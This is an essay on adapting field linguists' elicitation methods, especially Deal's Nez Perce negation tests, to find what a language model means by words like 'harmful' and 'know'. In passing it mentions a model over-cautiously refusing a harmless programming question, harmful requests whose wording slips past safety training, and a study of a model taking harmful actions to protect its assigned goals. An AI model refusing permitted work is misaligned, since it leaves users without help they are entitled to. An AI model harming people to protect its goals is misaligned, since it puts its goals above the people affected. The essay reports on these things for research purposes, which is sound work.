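# Using field linguists' elicitation methods to find out what a language model's words mean

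## Words, concepts and evidence about meaning

Semantic fieldworkers study what words and sentences mean by working directly with speakers of a language. Linguists have done this for over a century, often on languages with few speakers. Fieldworkers describe a situation, ask a speaker (the consultant) whether a sentence would be true or fitting in it, and use the answers to choose between hypotheses about a word. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, pose a similar problem. They learn to use English fluently by training on huge amounts of text, although nobody wrote down for them what any of the words mean.

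Suppose an investigator shows a model a few hundred requests and asks whether each is "harmful". The model answers yes to a request for bomb-making instructions and no to a request for a cake recipe, and all its answers match the investigator's. At least two candidate meanings (rival hypotheses about what a word means) fit these answers, so the match doesn't show that the model and the investigator mean the same thing by the word. The word may describe requests where acting on the reply could hurt somebody, or requests of a kind that the developers trained the model to refuse. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, so both meanings fit the same requests in an ordinary list.

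The two candidate meanings differ on "How to kill a Python process", a programmer's harmless question about stopping a program that an over-cautious model may refuse. They differ in the opposite direction on a dangerous request whose wording gets past the model's training. Fieldworkers look for cases like these, called contrastive contexts, in which two candidate meanings predict different judgments. The few hundred requests contained none, and a few hundred more of the same sort would not have helped to distinguish the meanings.

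Researchers who measure harm differ in much this way. Many have one model grade another's replies, following written instructions that define the word. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), the grader judges how far a reply could cause harm if a user read, believed or acted on it. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of such measures, lists one set of instructions that covers replies promoting harm or illegal activity, and another that covers replies carrying out an instruction the policy forbids, which can include harmless ones.

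### Extension, concept and reference

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. For example, the extension of "harmful request" is all harmful requests, including those nobody has checked. A concept is whatever in a speaker or model governs how they use a word to classify things and draw inferences. A child who calls cows "dog" has a different concept of dog from her parents'. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, as "the Evening Star" stands for the planet Venus.

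A sentence's truth conditions are what the world must be like for it to be true. In *Varieties of semantic evidence*, the linguist Krifka uses the example of John F. Kennedy's "Ich bin ein Berliner", which is true if the speaker is a citizen of Berlin when they say it. Kennedy was not, so the sentence was false, but what he meant by it (that the United States would not give up West Berlin) was probably true.

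A sentence is felicitous if it is appropriate in its context, and a true sentence can be infelicitous. Matthewson, in *Semantic fieldwork*, imagines a mother of three who answers "I have two" when a colleague asks how many children she has. Her answer is true on the standard analysis, since anyone with three children has two, but it sounds wrong to English speakers. If a speaker answers only yes or no, a linguist may not be able to tell whether they are judging truth or felicity. Krifka reports an experiment in which children up to the age of 11 accepted "some giraffes have long necks" for a picture where all the giraffes had them. Most adults found the sentence inappropriate, but that does not show that "some" means "not all".

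Two expressions can also have the same extension, meaning that they apply to the same things, but express different concepts. Quine (1951) observed in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. If every animal with one organ has the other, a linguist could ask a consultant whether an unfamiliar word applies to each animal on Earth and still not learn which of the two it means, because both meanings predict the same answers. It would help to ask whether the word applies to an imaginary animal with a heart and no kidneys. It would also help to ask whether, if the word applies to an animal, it follows that something inside the animal pumps blood.

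"Harmful" is the easier case. "Could hurt somebody" and "of a kind the model was trained to refuse" differ in extension, and the investigator simply had not sampled where they differ. That is underdetermination: the evidence at hand fits several hypotheses, though more evidence might decide between them. (Quine later argued, with a story about a field linguist and a rabbit, that some of the problem survives all possible evidence.)

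### Three questions in one

"What does the model's word pick out?" can be a question about English. "Harmful" has a public meaning that no single user sets. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of "+", which means addition, perhaps because of how the community uses it. By that standard, a model that calls a cake recipe harmful has made a mistake, and the meaning of "harmful" hasn't changed. Whether the model's own words have this public meaning is in dispute.

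The question of what a model's word means can also be about the model's concept, or how this particular model classifies things and draws inferences with the word. A person's concept can likewise differ from the word's meaning in the language. When Joseph Banks, the naturalist on Captain Cook's first voyage, asked the Guugu Yimidhirr people of Australia what they called the hopping animals, he wrote down "kangaroo" and took it for the name of the whole family. As Krifka retells it, *gangurru* applied only to one large black species. A linguist studying Guugu Yimidhirr and a biographer studying Banks would give different answers about the word, and both would be right.

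Asking what a model's word means can also mean asking which internal state accompanies the word when the model uses it. Knowing what the word means in English and how the model classifies things with it does not settle this. Researchers had found an internal pattern that controls whether a model refuses a request, and they often assumed that the same pattern represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that it did not. Understanding their evidence requires some account of what can be measured inside a model.

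### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for which token comes next. To write a reply, the program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. So an investigator can pose a question with two permitted answers, A and B, and read the probability of each before the model has written anything. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the score of A minus the score of B. This is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is 2 higher.

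Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, used this method on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave it many pairs of harms, asked which harm in each pair was more severe, and averaged over variants of the prompt. A single scale, running from short delays up to a hundred deaths, matched the direction of 98% of the comparisons. An ordering that regular is evidence of a stable concept, but weaker evidence that the concept is severity, since a scale of how strongly people condemn each act might produce nearly the same order.

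Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it turns text into probabilities. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them. One can treat each list as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To look for "cat", in Chalmers's example, a researcher records the activations for pictures of cats and for other pictures, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The result is often a direction, a line in the activation space along which the property appears to vary. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) averages the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages as its "harmfulness direction".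 It then uses this direction to give each prompt a harmfulness score based on its activations.

In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations to see how the output changes. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether square e4 held a black tile. When researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because a probe can succeed by detecting any pattern that happens to correlate with the property.

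Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes trained to separate malicious requests from benign ones had largely learned how malicious requests are phrased. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. The researchers then had another model rewrite the malicious requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes got between 8% and 37% of these right and labelled the rest malicious. When the researchers had the harmless requests rephrased to break up the sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

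The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues directly asked three of them to classify requests from two well-known collections of harmful prompts, they were right at least 96% of the time. Probes on the same three models, trained on other collections, caught between 2% and 43% of those requests. The direct questions covered ordinary requests, not the bread-making kind. Treating the probe's classifications as the model's concept of harm would have been a mistake.

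To separate the two candidate meanings of "harmful", Zhao and colleagues looked at harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it accepts. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harm, so a refused but harmless request lay near the other harmless ones. At the tokens after the instruction, just before the reply, the activations grouped by refusal instead. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

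The researchers then asked a model whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, and it answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed the answer to yes, but adding the refusal direction did not. So these models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, even though an ordinary list of requests does not separate them, and the answer to a question about causing harm depends on the harmfulness direction. This does not establish the same for the word "harmful", which the question did not contain.

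### The kinds of evidence

Krifka's survey covers what linguists have to go on with human speakers, and most of it has some counterpart for models.

**Use.** Fieldworkers record conversations and stories, and for an extinct language such records are the only evidence. But they may not include the case that would settle what a word means. For example, English speakers say that "John is the tallest student" is not true if John and Mary are equally tall and taller than everyone else, but Krifka doubts that one could learn this from a collection of texts. Matthewson compares relying on texts alone to studying gravity by waiting for apples to fall. An investigator can have a model produce as much text as they want to read, but the deciding case may still be missing.

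Linguists can also point at things, though pointing can be misunderstood. Cook pointed at the ground on a Pacific island, heard *tanna*, and took it for the island's name, but the word means "earth". An investigator and a model share no surroundings, so the investigator has to supply the scene as text or, for some models, as a picture.

*Linguistically establishing discourse context* (AnderBois and Henderson, 2013) describes judgment tasks, in which the researcher gives the consultant a grammatical sentence and a context, and asks whether the sentence is true or felicitous in that context. The context includes both the facts and the conversation so far. After "John went to Paris", it is fine to add "John also went to Prague", but "Mary also went to Prague" is odd. Researchers can ask a language model the same kind of question and use its next-token probabilities to get a graded answer.

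What speakers infer from a sentence, and what they think they can deny, is evidence of what it means. If someone says "It is unfortunate that it is raining" and the reply is "No, it isn't", the reply denies that the rain is unfortunate and takes the rain for granted. Krifka treats this as evidence from communicative behaviour. It matters most when candidate meanings apply to the same things, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" do. A model can answer questions about what follows from a sentence as readily as a person can.

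**Action.** Commands often produce visible results, and linguists ask children to act out a sentence with toys or to reward a puppet when it says something true. A model with access to software tools can also act, for example by sending an email. Jaipersaud and Creager had a model choose between doing harm to protect a goal and giving the goal up, and its one-token choice predicted its tool call almost perfectly. The call came after the choice, which may have inflated the agreement. In their other set-ups, the model took the harmful action more often when it had to respond with a tool call than when it could write freely, and less often when it had to discover the relevant facts for itself.

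Krifka also counts paraphrase and translation as evidence about meaning, and hardly anyone could compile a dictionary without them. But they explain one meaning in terms of another, so he treats them as a source of hypotheses to test with other methods.

Linguists have the advantage that their consultants are people. When a linguist points at a rabbit, the consultant could in theory take the gesture to mean the rabbit's parts. Krifka sets that possibility aside because humans share broad ways of dividing the world into objects and kinds, and he cites evidence that babies have a concept of objects before they have language. An investigator cannot simply assume that a language model shares these divisions, and has to test whether it does.

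A model's internal processing, however, is easier to observe than a person's. Linguists time people's answers, track their eye movements and record their brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp register a characteristic wave about 400 milliseconds after an absurd word, such as "socks" in "I like my coffee with cream and socks". But they detect only the combined activity of groups of a thousand or more neurons near the surface, and brain scanners that locate activity precisely are slow. An investigator with access to a model's network can record every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same sentence again.

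This abundant evidence still needs interpreting. Chalmers distinguishes theories on which a state represents whatever it carries information about from theories on which it represents whatever it is used for. Probes give evidence about the information a state carries, and interventions give evidence about its use. He writes that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open. The problem with abstract concepts may also apply to harm. Krifka raises a related doubt about brain injuries that take away people's names for tools or animals. It is unclear whether these injuries damage language or an earlier ability to sort objects into categories. Similarly, when an intervention changes how a model uses a word, it is unclear whether the intervention affected the model's language or its ability to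 categorize.

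## How a linguist separates two candidate meanings

Nez Perce, a language of the Columbia River plateau in north-western North America, had about thirty speakers around 2010. Its verbs can carry a suffix, *o'qa*, which speakers translate into English sometimes as "can" and sometimes as "should". In *Modals without scales*, Deal (2011) investigated what the suffix means.

In Deal's first example, someone helping a friend pack for a camping trip hands over two blankets and says a Nez Perce sentence that translates word for word as "take-*o'qa* you these two blanket". Deal gave her consultants two English translations, "You can take these two blankets" and "You should take these two blankets". They accepted both and said that sentences paired like this "mean the same thing". The two English sentences clearly differ in meaning, so she took the remark to be about how each one relates to the Nez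 Perce sentence.

She worked with four speakers on field trips between 2007 and 2010, and checked each point with more than one of them when she could. Speakers translated the blankets sentence both from and into English, with the same result. She first ran the translation tasks aloud and later repeated them with written materials. The result is therefore unlikely to be one speaker's slip. But translations are weak evidence about meaning, and these were consistent with at least two candidate meanings.

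The suffix could be ambiguous between "can" and "should". Or it could mean only "can", and speakers also use it for duties because Nez Perce has no word like "must" that would fit better. Deal argued for the second. In English, "Employees can wash their hands" would be a strange notice to hang where washing is compulsory. On her account, that is mainly because English has words like "must" that would fit better, rather than because of what "can" means.

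### "Some" without "all"

If a teacher says "Some of our students passed", listeners usually conclude that some of them failed. But the sentence is also true if everyone passed, so the teacher can add "in fact, they all did" without contradiction. The conclusion that some failed is called a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" form a scale, on which "all" is stronger.

On the account that began with the philosopher Paul Grice, the listener reasons about why the speaker chose a particular word. The teacher knows the results, is trying to be informative, and could have said "all". Since the teacher didn't, the sentence with "all" is presumably false. On a more recent account, the grammar produces the "not all" meaning by adding a silent counterpart of "only" to the sentence. On both accounts, the implicature requires a stronger word that the speaker could have used.

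Deal then imagines a newly discovered variety of English that has "some" but no "all". Its speakers would accept "Some students passed" equally well for a pass rate of 50% or 100%. A visiting linguist would probably report that "some" can mean either "some" or "all", and bilingual speakers would seem to confirm this by translating both words as "some". Negated sentences would be evidence against that report, because "It's false that some students passed" fits only a pass rate of 0%, as in ordinary English. Speakers would therefore have trouble translating "Not all the students passed".

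"Can" and "must" are related in the same way. Semanticists analyse both as claims about possible worlds, or ways things could go. Suppose the rules of a house allow three ways for the evening to go. "The dog can stay outside" is true if the dog stays outside in at least one of the three (written ◇*p*), and "the dog must stay outside" is true if it stays outside in all three (□*p*). The "can" sentence is therefore true whenever the "must" sentence is. When both are true, English speakers avoid "can" because "must" is more informative. If English had no "must", they would have no reason to avoid "can".

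Negation reverses the order of strength. "The dog can't stay outside" (¬◇*p*) is true only if the dog stays outside in none of the three cases. "The dog doesn't have to stay outside" (¬□*p*) is true if it comes in in at least one of them. If the dog is outside in exactly one case, the second sentence is true and the first is false. So replacing "must" with "can" keeps a true sentence true when there is no negation, but replacing "doesn't have to" with "can't" can make it false.

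### The suffix under negation

The two hypotheses therefore predict the following judgments.

| Situation | Sentence | If *o'qa* is ambiguous | If *o'qa* means only "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is allowed but not required | "you go-*o'qa*" | accept | accept |
| Leaving is required | "you go-*o'qa*" | accept | accept |
| Leaving is forbidden | "not you go-*o'qa*" | accept | accept |
| Leaving is allowed but not required | "not you go-*o'qa*" | accept, as "you don't have to go" | reject |

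Only the last row is a contrastive context. The other three fit both hypotheses, just as the ordinary requests fitted both meanings of "harmful".

Negated *o'qa* sentences were acceptable when something was ruled out. In one of Deal's examples, a referee tells an injured player that, according to the rules, the player can't play. For the last row, she described a person who thinks they have to leave, and asked whether you could tell them they don't have to by saying *wéet'u 'ee kiyó'qa*, "not you go-*o'qa*". The consultant rejected it, saying "That's a different conversation, not this one," and explained that the sentence just means "you can't go".

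She got the same kind of answer for a situation in which she wanted to tell somebody who was trying to memorise her phone number, "You don't have to remember it, here's my card". The consultant said that with *o'qa* the sentence meant "you wouldn't remember". The consultants had understood both situations, since they could express them in other ways. For the first they offered "They are not making you go; you will stay here", and for the second a sentence beginning "I'm not making you remember it".

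The test assumes that the scope of "not", the part of the sentence it applies to, includes both the verb and its suffix. If the suffix could apply to the negated verb instead, a suffix meaning only "can" would be acceptable in the last row of the table, because "it is possible that you don't go" is equivalent to "you don't have to go" (◇¬*p* is the same as ¬□*p*). The ambiguity hypothesis would be harder to test too, because a "must" sense could produce the "can't" reading. "It is necessary that you don't go" amounts to "you can't go". Word order doesn't show the scope in English, where "you must not go" forbids somebody to go but "you need not go" doesn't.

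So Deal had to argue separately that word order is a guide in Nez Perce. The word for "not", *wéet'u*, always comes before the verb. A pronoun that otherwise means "what" can mean "anything" when it follows *wéet'u*, as in "I didn't eat anything", but not when it comes before. This suggests that *wéet'u* applies to whatever follows it, which always includes the verb and its suffix. She also tested this more directly with consultants, who accepted "The police would never find me" as a translation of a negated *o'qa* sentence and rejected "It's possible that the police won't ever find me".

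A defender of the ambiguity hypothesis could still reply that the pronoun evidence applies only to the pronoun, and that the "must" sense of *o'qa* may be an exception that takes scope over negation, as English "must" does.

### "All" and "if"

That reply doesn't help with sentences that contain no negation. The phrase after "all" also reverses which of the two meanings makes the stronger claim, and Deal used this in a scene where people are clearing out a cooler. Consultants accepted both "They are throwing away a lot of food that they could eat" and "They are throwing away a lot of food that they should eat" as translations of one sentence. When she changed "a lot of" to "all", they accepted only "could".

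We would expect this if the suffix means only "can". Food that people should eat is also food that they could eat. Anyone who throws away a lot of food they should eat is therefore throwing away a lot of food they could eat, so the "could" sentence is true in both cases. But people who throw away everything they should eat and keep the junk food are not throwing away everything they could eat.

Deal got the same result with if-clauses. In "If he has an injured leg, the doctor needs to see him right away", a clause with the suffix *o'qa* was an acceptable translation of "the doctor needs to see him". When Deal moved that clause to the "if" part of a sentence, it could only mean that the doctor can see him. If the suffix were ambiguous, the clause should have kept both meanings.

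The same data count against a third hypothesis, which Rullmann, Matthewson and Davis proposed for similar words in St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia. They argue that such a word means "must", or "in all the worlds under consideration", but that speakers can narrow down which worlds they consider. If they narrow them far enough, the claim becomes about as weak as one with "can". Deal points out that a word like this should stay flexible under negation, and *o'qa* doesn't.

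Speakers' preferences support the same conclusion. St'át'imcets speakers tend to prefer the stronger reading of their words, while Nez Perce speakers tend to prefer the weaker one. When Deal offered a sentence with the suffix *o'qa* as a translation of "According to the rules, I should leave", one consultant objected that it was "just saying I could go out". The consultant would have had little reason to object if "should" were a full sense of the suffix.

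The second half of Deal's hypothesis is that Nez Perce has no stronger rival to *o'qa*, so she checked the other forms that might be one. Several particles mean things like "maybe" and "surely", but they concern what the evidence supports, which *o'qa* can't express. When she tried *o'qa* for "she could like it", about a cat that, as far as she knew, had never been offered dog food, the consultant said "You don't know that for a fact". The particles therefore don't compete with *o'qa*, because they apply to different matters. A participle rather like English "edible" also expresses possibility, so it isn't stronger. The last candidate, an old suffix *'ax̂*, seems to mean the same as *o'qa*. A 1914 translation of parts of the Bible sometimes gives one in a footnote as an alternative to the other.

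The speakers' own translations suggest that Nez Perce has no word for "have to", though this is hard to prove and somebody could still find one. For "If I have to call the doctor, I will", one speaker gave a sentence meaning "If you're really sick, then I will call him". A speaker with a plain word for "have to" would presumably have used it. Nez Perce also can't express "you must go" with "can" and two negations, as in "it is not possible that you don't go", because *wéet'u* ("not") can't apply to the verb separately from its suffix. Deal concludes that the language has no exact translation of "you don't have to go".

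### Other languages that pass the negation test

Negation gave a clear result for *o'qa*, but other words need further tests. *Limited variable-force modals and the interactions of scal{ar,eless} implicatures* (Newkirk 2022) describes one from Kinande, a Bantu language of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The verb prefix *anga* can mean "can" or "should", though never the stronger "must". With negation in the same clause, it behaves just like *o'qa*. Speakers can use it to say that an injured player can't play, but not to say "you don't have to play".

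However, *anga* can still mean either "should" or "can" after "every". Newkirk describes one woman who reads only the books on a list of what everyone should read, and another who reads whatever she can get. The same Kinande sentence, with only the name changed, describes both women. It means "reads every book that she should read" for the first and "reads every book that she can read" for the second. Deal's explanation of *o'qa* therefore doesn't extend to *anga*.

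*Modal Force and its Realization across Languages* (Agha and Jeretič 2026) compares four such words, from Nez Perce, Kinande, Swedish and Siona, a language of Ecuador. With negation in the same clause, all four express only possibility, so a linguist who tested only negation would have recorded them as having the same meaning. In other contexts they differ. For example, Siona *ba'iji* means "must" in a plain sentence and either "can" or "must" in an if-clause.

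The Siona word also complicates the idea that a word stays weak when it has no stronger rival. Jeretič (2021), in *Neg-Raising Modals and Scaleless Implicatures*, argues that a word for possibility can be strengthened to mean necessity when it has no stronger rival. Newkirk sets out how this could work. With three possible worlds, as before, a sentence claims that something happens in at least one of them. Its alternatives make the same claim about fewer worlds, such as the first alone, or the second and third. If the language has no "must" to rule out, the listener can add all these claims together without contradiction. Together they imply that the thing happens in all three worlds, which is what "must" means. This can't happen in English, because the listener has already concluded that "must" is false.

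Two languages can both lack a word for "must" and still differ in whether their word for "can" is strengthened to mean "must". On Jeretič's account, *ba'iji* is strengthened this way, so the lack of a word for "must" can't be the whole reason *o'qa* stays weak in plain sentences. This doesn't affect Deal's evidence about what *o'qa* means.

### The general method

The procedure works for many kinds of words. The linguist lists candidate meanings, looks for a context in which they predict different judgments, keeps everything else the same, collects the speaker's judgment and revises the list.

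A contrastive context can only distinguish among the meanings that somebody thought of, and it will still favour one of them even if all are wrong. For example, anyone who used negation to choose between Deal's first two hypotheses would have thought the Kinande prefix was a plain word for "can".

The linguist does the second step mostly on paper, writing out the truth conditions of the sentence under each candidate meaning and looking for a situation where they differ. For *o'qa*, this meant noticing that negation reverses the order of strength.

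There are two ways to keep everything else the same, and Matthewson illustrates both from Gitksan, another language of British Columbia. One is to fix the context and change the sentence, as Deal did in changing "a lot of" to "all". In a context where somebody decides on the spot to offer to bring fry bread to a dinner, consultants accepted one way of talking about the future ("I'll bring fry bread") and rejected another ("I'm going to bring fry bread"), which reported a plan instead of making an offer. The other is to fix the sentence and change the context. Researchers tested "Florence went riding yesterday", with a marker showing that the speaker had heard this from somebody, in a context where Florence spoke before her ride and in one where she spoke after it. Consultants accepted both, which is evidence that the marker can be used whether the report came before or after the event.

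The linguist also needs to know why a consultant rejects a sentence, because the reason may be its grammar, its meaning or something else entirely. Matthewson cites a Hausa speaker who rejected a good sentence about a man called Audu cooking beans and, when asked why, said "men don't cook". Deal's consultant, by contrast, said what the rejected sentence did mean, which showed that the problem was its meaning. Matthewson therefore doesn't restrict her consultants to a numerical scale. She usually asks "How does this sound?" and records whatever they say.

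Inferring a meaning from judgments also requires assuming that, in a given context, speakers of any language accept and reject sentences that express the same propositions. Deal stated this assumption in later work that Matthewson quotes. If Nez Perce speakers had a custom of never telling people that they are free to stay, for example, their rejection would not be evidence about what *o'qa* means. Such a custom is unlikely, because they readily offered paraphrases.

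Matthewson cites the linguist Judith Tonhauser, who collects around five pieces of data for each hypothesis from three to five speakers, and typically reports a hypothesis only if all the speakers agree. Deal's four speakers are normal by that standard. Like most fieldworkers, Deal reports selected examples and comments rather than a count of judgments, so readers have to trust that there were few exceptions.

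### Whether to ask speakers at all

Some linguists think that fieldworkers shouldn't collect judgments in this way. Alexandra Aikhenvald is an authority on evidentials, which are grammatical markers that show how the speaker knows something. In a 2018 handbook that Matthewson quotes, she warned that elicitation, or prompting speakers for sentences and judgments, is likely to produce "unnatural, artificial results". She argued that invented examples and translations can hardly capture a category that has no ready equivalent in the researcher's language, and that researchers who start from hypotheses risk finding English categories in every language. In *Speaking about knowledge* (2023), Aikhenvald's examples from Tariana, an Arawak language of Brazil, all come from natural speech. She has worked with Tariana speakers for over thirty years and has more than thirty hours of recordings.

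Matthewson replies that recordings can't show what speakers would reject. For example, Aikhenvald wants fieldworkers to find out whether an evidential can attach to a noun phrase. If no recording contains an example, a linguist can't tell whether it is impossible or just rare, but one who elicits can construct a sentence, set up a suitable context and ask speakers whether they accept it. Recordings also couldn't establish the decisive fact about *o'qa*, which is that it can't mean "don't have to" when negated. If a thousand Nez Perce stories contained no example with that meaning, that might only be because nobody in them needed to say it.

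Matthewson answers the charge of finding English everywhere by saying that a hypothesis is only a starting point, which the data can overturn. Deal's study supports her answer, since it began with English translations and found that Nez Perce can't exactly express something that is easy to say in English.

Aikhenvald's recordings contain things an elicitor could easily have missed. In one voice message, a Tariana speaker told her that a payment had arrived in his bank account. He had seen the statement himself, but he used the evidential marker for things inferred where one would expect the marker for things seen. One of her Tariana teachers explained that the listener hadn't seen the statement. A linguist who assumed that evidentials depend only on the speaker's evidence would have had no reason to vary what the listener had seen. Natural speech is a very good source of candidate meanings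 like this one.

But Aikhenvald also writes that the marker for things one feels or hears would be unacceptable in a sentence about somebody else's nausea, and supports this with a speaker's remark that "one cannot feel what others feel". This is a judgment about a sentence nobody had said, so her own description depends on at least some evidence of the kind Matthewson defends.

The two sides may also disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Balykova (2026), in *"Natural" and "elicited" language data*, argues that fieldworkers should drop the terms "natural" and "elicited" because they use them so inconsistently. For instance, a story told at a linguist's request is natural by some definitions and elicited by others. She quotes the linguist R. M. W. Dixon. Aikhenvald relies on him for the view that "grammatical elicitation" should play no role in fieldwork, but in 2007 Dixon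 used that phrase to mean asking speakers to translate a list of sentences from a shared language. He also recommended "judicious elicitation" in the speakers' own language to fill gaps and check generalisations.

If that is the target, the objection is a good one against translation prompts. Deal used them heavily, and on their own they would have left her with a suffix that means both "can" and "should". The objection is much weaker against asking whether a sentence fits a situation. *Context and consciousness*, an article on documenting evidentials, grants that direct elicitation is efficient but warns, more specifically, that it can miss markers that speakers aren't aware of using. This was probably not a serious problem for Deal, because her consultants could discuss *o'qa* sentences in detail.

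## Asking a language model for judgments in context

An investigator can also try a fieldworker's tests on a language model's words. The word "know", for example, might mean "believe truly and with good grounds" (the truth meaning) or "believe confidently" (the confidence meaning). People who are sure of something are often right, so both meanings fit most ordinary uses of the word.

### Four contexts for "know"

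To separate the two meanings, the investigator needs contexts in which truth and confidence vary independently while the grounds for the belief stay the same. Suppose Priya reads on the timetable at her stop that the last bus leaves at 10:40, and believes it. In some versions, the bus does leave at 10:40. In others, the company moved it to 10:15 that morning and hasn't replaced the timetable yet. In either case, Priya may be sure enough to bet a week's wages on the time or too unsure to bet anything. The investigator then asks the model to judge the sentence "Priya knows that the last bus leaves at 10:40" in each version.

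The last column of this table shows invented results, as if the investigator had written ten different stories of this kind, each in all four versions, and got a yes or no for each version.

| Belief | Priya is | Truth meaning predicts | Confidence meaning predicts | "Yes" answers (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | sure | yes | yes | 9 of 10 |
| true | unsure | yes | no | 7 of 10 |
| false | sure | no | yes | 5 of 10 |
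| false | unsure | no | no | 3 of 10 |

Only the two middle rows are contrastive contexts. In the top and bottom rows, the two meanings agree on the correct answer, so we can use those rows to measure how reliable the model is without knowing which meaning is right. This imaginary model answers yes 90% of the time when the correct answer is yes, and 30% of the time when it is no.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answers if one meaning is right, divided by their probability if the other is right. When Priya's belief is true but she is unsure of it, a yes favours the truth meaning by 3 to 1 (0.9 against 0.3), and a no favours the confidence meaning by 7 to 1 (0.7 against 0.1). Seven yeses and three noes give 3⁷/7³, or about 6.4 to 1 for the truth meaning. When her belief is false but she is sure of it, each no favours the truth meaning by 7 to 1 and each yes favours the confidence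 meaning by 3 to 1. Five of each give 7⁵/3⁵, or about 69 to 1 for the truth meaning. Multiplying the two results gives 441 to 1 for the truth meaning.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks. The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent, but ten similar stories may share a flaw. The ratio also compares only two meanings. A third candidate, "believes truly, with good grounds and confidently", predicts "no" in both middle rows. It fits the answers exactly as well as the truth meaning does when the belief is false, so the ratio in favor of the truth meaning over this candidate is only 6.4 to 1.

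The truth meaning may not be quite right for English either. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge. If the timetable is years out of date and gives the right time by coincidence, Priya's belief is true and justified, but many people would deny that she knows when the bus leaves. Testing for this would require a fifth context.

### Asking, or comparing probabilities

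The investigator can get the judgments in two ways. One is to ask the model "Is it correct to say that Priya knows that the last bus leaves at 10:40?" and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The other is to give the model only the story and calculate how probable the sentence about Priya is as its continuation. If the model's "know" requires truth, the sentence should be more probable after the version in which the last bus does leave at 10:40 than after the version in which it doesn't.

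However, the story affects the probability of every sentence, not just this one. The false version mentions 10:15, which probably makes any sentence with "10:40" in it less likely. The investigator can therefore measure a control sentence in the same two contexts and subtract its change:

effect = [log P(test | true) − log P(test | false)] − [log P(control | true) − log P(control | false)]

In an invented example, the log probability of the "knows" sentence is −18 after the true version and −21 after the false one, a change of 3. The control goes from −17.5 to −19.5, a change of 2, so the effect is 1. In terms of probability, the "knows" sentence is about 20 times (e³) as probable after the true version as after the false one, and the control is about 7.4 times (e²) as probable, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 (e¹). The subtraction removes the context's effect on whatever the two sentences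 share, such as the names, the topic and the time of the bus.

Comparing against a control sentence doesn't remove the context's effects on the control's own verb. "Priya thinks that the last bus leaves at 10:40" differs from the "knows" sentence by only one word, but it may be a poor control. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 models, reports that both models and people were more likely to attribute a false belief to someone when the text used "thinks". That may be because "thinks" suggests that the speaker can't say "knows". If so, the control would become less probable after the context in which the bus does leave at 10:40, and "knows" would look more sensitive to truth than it is. "Priya read that the last bus leaves at 10:40" is safer, because it is true in all four contexts.

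The same subtraction works when a model is asked for its judgments. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert, which is known as Moore's paradox. It is much less odd if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, this context raised acceptance of the Moore sentences by 53 percentage points and of an ordinary coherent sentence by 6, a difference of 47. Without written reasoning, the rises were 40 and 15 points, a difference of 25.

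Probabilities are also a problem as evidence of truth conditions because a true sentence can be unlikely. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on both its message and its grammaticality. Linguists who study grammar can compare sentences with nearly the same message, so that mostly the grammar differs. In the test of "know", however, the investigator is asking about the message itself. After a story that says when the bus leaves and how sure Priya is, a writer may have no reason to add that she knows, even if she does.

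### Which method works better

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring a model's word probabilities with asking it questions. They tested six models, the most advanced of which were versions of GPT-3.5. For example, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and also asked the models which word was more likely to come next. Measuring probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking questions. The results of the two methods also agreed less as the questions became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge, since it may have trouble with the question itself.

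Larger models have changed this. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, then it "only serves drinks at the BAR", but it doesn't follow that it "only serves DRINKS at the bar". Scores based on probabilities were above chance for every model, and small models did badly when asked for a judgment. But the three best scores came from asking a larger model to choose between the two sentences. The highest was 95.3%, for Gemma 4 31B.

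Pasternak suggests that chat models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so every emphasised sentence is improbable and the differences between such sentences are hard to detect. He tested this by marking emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which models are even less likely to produce. As he predicted, accuracy fell more when he compared sentence probabilities than when he asked the model to choose between two sentences.

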